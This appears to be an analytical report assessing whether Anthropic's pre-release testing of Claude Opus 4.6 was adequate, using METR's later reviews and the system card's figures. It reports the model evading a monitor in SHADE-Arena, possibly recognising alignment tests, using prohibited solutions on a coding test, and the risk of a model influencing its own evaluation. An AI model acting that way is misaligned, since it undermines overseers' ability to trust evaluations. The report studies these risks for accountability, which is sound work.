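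Internal teams tested the model and wrote a report, a separate team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The internal teams tested several snapshots, including helpful-only versions, and generally counted the highest score from any of them. This is good elicitation practice, and far more than an outside evaluator could do in a week. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

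#### Biology

Opus 4.6 did so well on the automated biology tests that most of them could no longer rule out that it had reached the higher threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on expert red-teaming and on trials that measured how much the model helped people.

In one trial, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those with Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8. The result was above both this threshold and Anthropic's previous one of 4.5.

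The experts working with Opus 4.6 had three days, while those who worked with Opus 4.5 had four and made 5.6 critical errors. The shorter trial may have made Opus 4.6 look less helpful than it was, which is the problem outside evaluators complain about. The lost day probably did not change the conclusion, because the errors would have had to fall by 73% to reach the threshold.

In the other trial, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic still called its conclusion on biology "less clear" than it would like, partly because it had limited information about how real attackers work.

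#### Automated research

The case for ruling out AI R&D-4 was weaker. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic had planned to rely on, so the decision rested primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of better tools and scaffolding would probably make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already replace one. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and reported that each had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as none out of 16.

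Even a unanimous answer from 16 people would be limited evidence. If they were a random sample of the staff, up to about 17% of all staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.17)^16 is about 0.05.

One test shows how much a scaffold could matter. Opus 4.6 had to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work. The model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one.

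The result with the standard scaffold needed to improve by a factor of 300/190, or about 1.6, to reach the 40-hour threshold, and the better scaffold improved it by a factor of about 2.2. A tester who had only the standard scaffold would therefore have wrongly placed the model below the threshold. Anthropic similarly wrote that its current tools might be holding back some of the model's ability. But this was a single task, and the model had used prohibited solutions in two parts of a kernel optimisation test of this kind.

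#### Signs of a shared deadline

Anthropic's staff also worked under time pressure. They used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own evaluation, though it did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also skipped three of 40 public hacking challenges because of "infrastructural and timing constraints".

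These passages are useful to an enforcer because they suggest that the release schedule limited the internal tests as well as the outside ones. They do not show that schedule pressure lowered any score. The three missing challenges hardly matter because the model solved nearly all the others.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, argued that Anthropic's procedures were "further breaking down". He said that once a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should either presume that the model has it or admit to needing better tests. That is a fair criticism of the reliance on the survey, but it is less persuasive for biology, where the model stayed well below the threshold in the trial that Anthropic had kept for harder cases.

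### What METR found afterwards

METR first measured the model's time horizon after the release. Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark* (2026) reports METR's 20 February estimate of about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR said its tasks had become too easy to measure the model well.

The true figure could also be lower. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls by 40% when METR leaves out its public tasks. A cut of that size would reduce 14.5 hours to about 8.7. The measurement therefore cannot show that Anthropic had underestimated the model.

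#### The March review of the sabotage report

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two main objections. The first is that the model may have recognised that Anthropic's alignment tests were tests, a concern Apollo had about its own. The second, which is closer to under-elicitation, is that there was "very limited evidence" putting an upper bound on what the model could do autonomously. METR doubted that a small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities, and noted that Anthropic had not used strong methods such as fine-tuning to test how well the model could conceal its reasoning.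 METR believed better tests were still feasible.

The review also shows how hard it is for outsiders to correct a published score. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 succeeded 46% of the time when it could plan in a hidden scratchpad. Anthropic called this an approximate upper bound, but METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. These two corrections would move the score in opposite directions, and there is no published estimate of the size of either.

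#### The May review of the automated research section

In its May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. With only the February Risk Report to rely on, METR would probably have disagreed.

Most of the problems concerned the survey:

- The most pessimistic answer that staff could choose about the model's abilities was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
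- The survey's title and wording may have nudged staff towards low answers. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, which could have put pressure on them to change their minds. METR saw only summaries of those conversations and had no particular reason to think the pressure was strong.
- One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

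METR also objected to the argument itself, because an AI that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction could speed up AI progress dramatically without meeting Anthropic's definition of full automation.

METR also saw some of Anthropic's private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and measurements of AI use inside the company. It considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough. METR was persuaded by its own testing and by the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

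None of that public experience existed on 5 February. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 was not dangerous in this way, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic had enough grounds for its decision that day. However, METR reviewed a later document, and Anthropic's executives may have seen evidence before the release that METR never saw.

### Grading the evidence

In the table, evidence is "strong" if it would establish the point without further documents, "weak" if it fits the charge but also has a good innocent explanation, and "missing" if nothing public supports the point.

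| Charge | Point to prove | Public evidence | Records that could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The windows were shorter than 20 business days | Strong | Access logs showing earlier or longer use |
| Access | The evaluators had too little time for their tests | Weak | Requests for more time and Anthropic's replies; CAISI's test plan |
| Elicitation | Anthropic under-elicited the model on at least one test | Strong | The full results of that test |
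| Elicitation | Anthropic's tests for its thresholds missed a material ability | Weak for AI research; missing for biology | Results with the experimental scaffold on other tasks; a rerun of the biology trial |
| Disclosure | Anthropic misdescribed the outside testing | Missing | The evaluators' drafts and Anthropic's edits |
| Disclosure | Anthropic misdescribed its staff survey | Weak | The five follow-up conversations, with dates |
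| Framework | Anthropic did not follow its scaling policy | Weak | The internal capabilities report and the criticism of it |

#### Access

Anthropic published how short the testing windows were, but it is harder to show that they were too short. Neither CAISI nor the UK institute is quoted as asking for more time, and Apollo did not say in its statement whether it asked Anthropic for an extension. If Apollo did ask and Anthropic refused because of the launch date, the evidence would be strong for Apollo's part of the testing.

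Anthropic's best answer is that the Code gives 20 days as an example, that government experts completed tests of the main risks, and that Apollo itself chose to stop. Anthropic could add that waiting for Apollo might have delayed the release for months with no guarantee of a clear result. An enforcer could reply that loss of control is one of the Code's named risks, and that three days of testing on one form of sabotage is a weak basis for assessing it.

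#### Elicitation

Anthropic itself made the most direct admission of under-elicitation. It tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, and found the model "clearly under-elicited at this task". The result was too unreliable to use, and Anthropic had no replacement ready.

That wording is close to what an enforcer would hope to find, but it concerns a test of sabotage ability that did not decide either capability threshold. Anthropic also disclosed the failure instead of presenting the low score as reassuring. This charge would require showing that the model had a material ability beyond anything Anthropic had measured, and no public test has shown that.

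Later hacking results do not fill the gap. AISI found that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic's own hacking tests had become too easy to measure the model's limit, but Anthropic had disclosed this on the release date and had added safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic's best answer on AI research is similar. It found the 427-fold speedup, published it and treated the model as being in a "gray zone", so the better scaffold revealed nothing Anthropic had overlooked. But this doesn't show how the model would have done on the other tasks with equally good tools.

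#### Disclosure

The present evidence does not support the charge that Anthropic concealed how short the outside tests were. Anthropic disclosed the three working days of testing and Apollo's statement that its work should not reassure anyone. The system card published on the release date already lists the sections on Apollo and the UK institute in its contents, and its list of later corrections mentions no change to either.

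The survey is a slightly stronger basis for enforcement. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model could fully automate the job, although one participant had never directly said so. This discrepancy could matter under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, because the survey was the main evidence for a decision under Anthropic's framework.

Anthropic would answer that it gave the original split of 11, three and two in the same system card, and explained there that it had contacted the five. A reader could see that the final figure depended on those conversations. Fifteen clear answers out of 16 would probably have led to the same decision, and a sincere and reasonable reading of the last person's reply would protect Anthropic under the statute. The charge would be considerably stronger if there were an email from before the release in which somebody questioned that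 reading.

#### Framework

Anthropic admitted that it could not cleanly rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Under its policy, a model past that threshold needs a certain level of security and a written case explaining how the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 already met the security requirement. Anthropic prepared the written case, the Sabotage Risk Report, as a precaution and published it five days after the release.

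This is its best answer to any of the charges, because it had largely done what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. An enforcer could still ask whether the policy required a finished report before release, and whether a report with the gaps METR found was good enough.

That defence is weaker for the biology threshold. Anthropic was uncertain there too, but it kept the existing safeguards rather than applying the next level as a precaution. The trial result of 6.6 errors, against a cutoff of 1.8, is the strongest public support for that decision. To challenge it, an enforcer would need the experts' individual scores and the internal team's criticism, neither of which Anthropic has published. CAISI and the UK institute were due to receive a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report, so at least two governments may already have some of this information.
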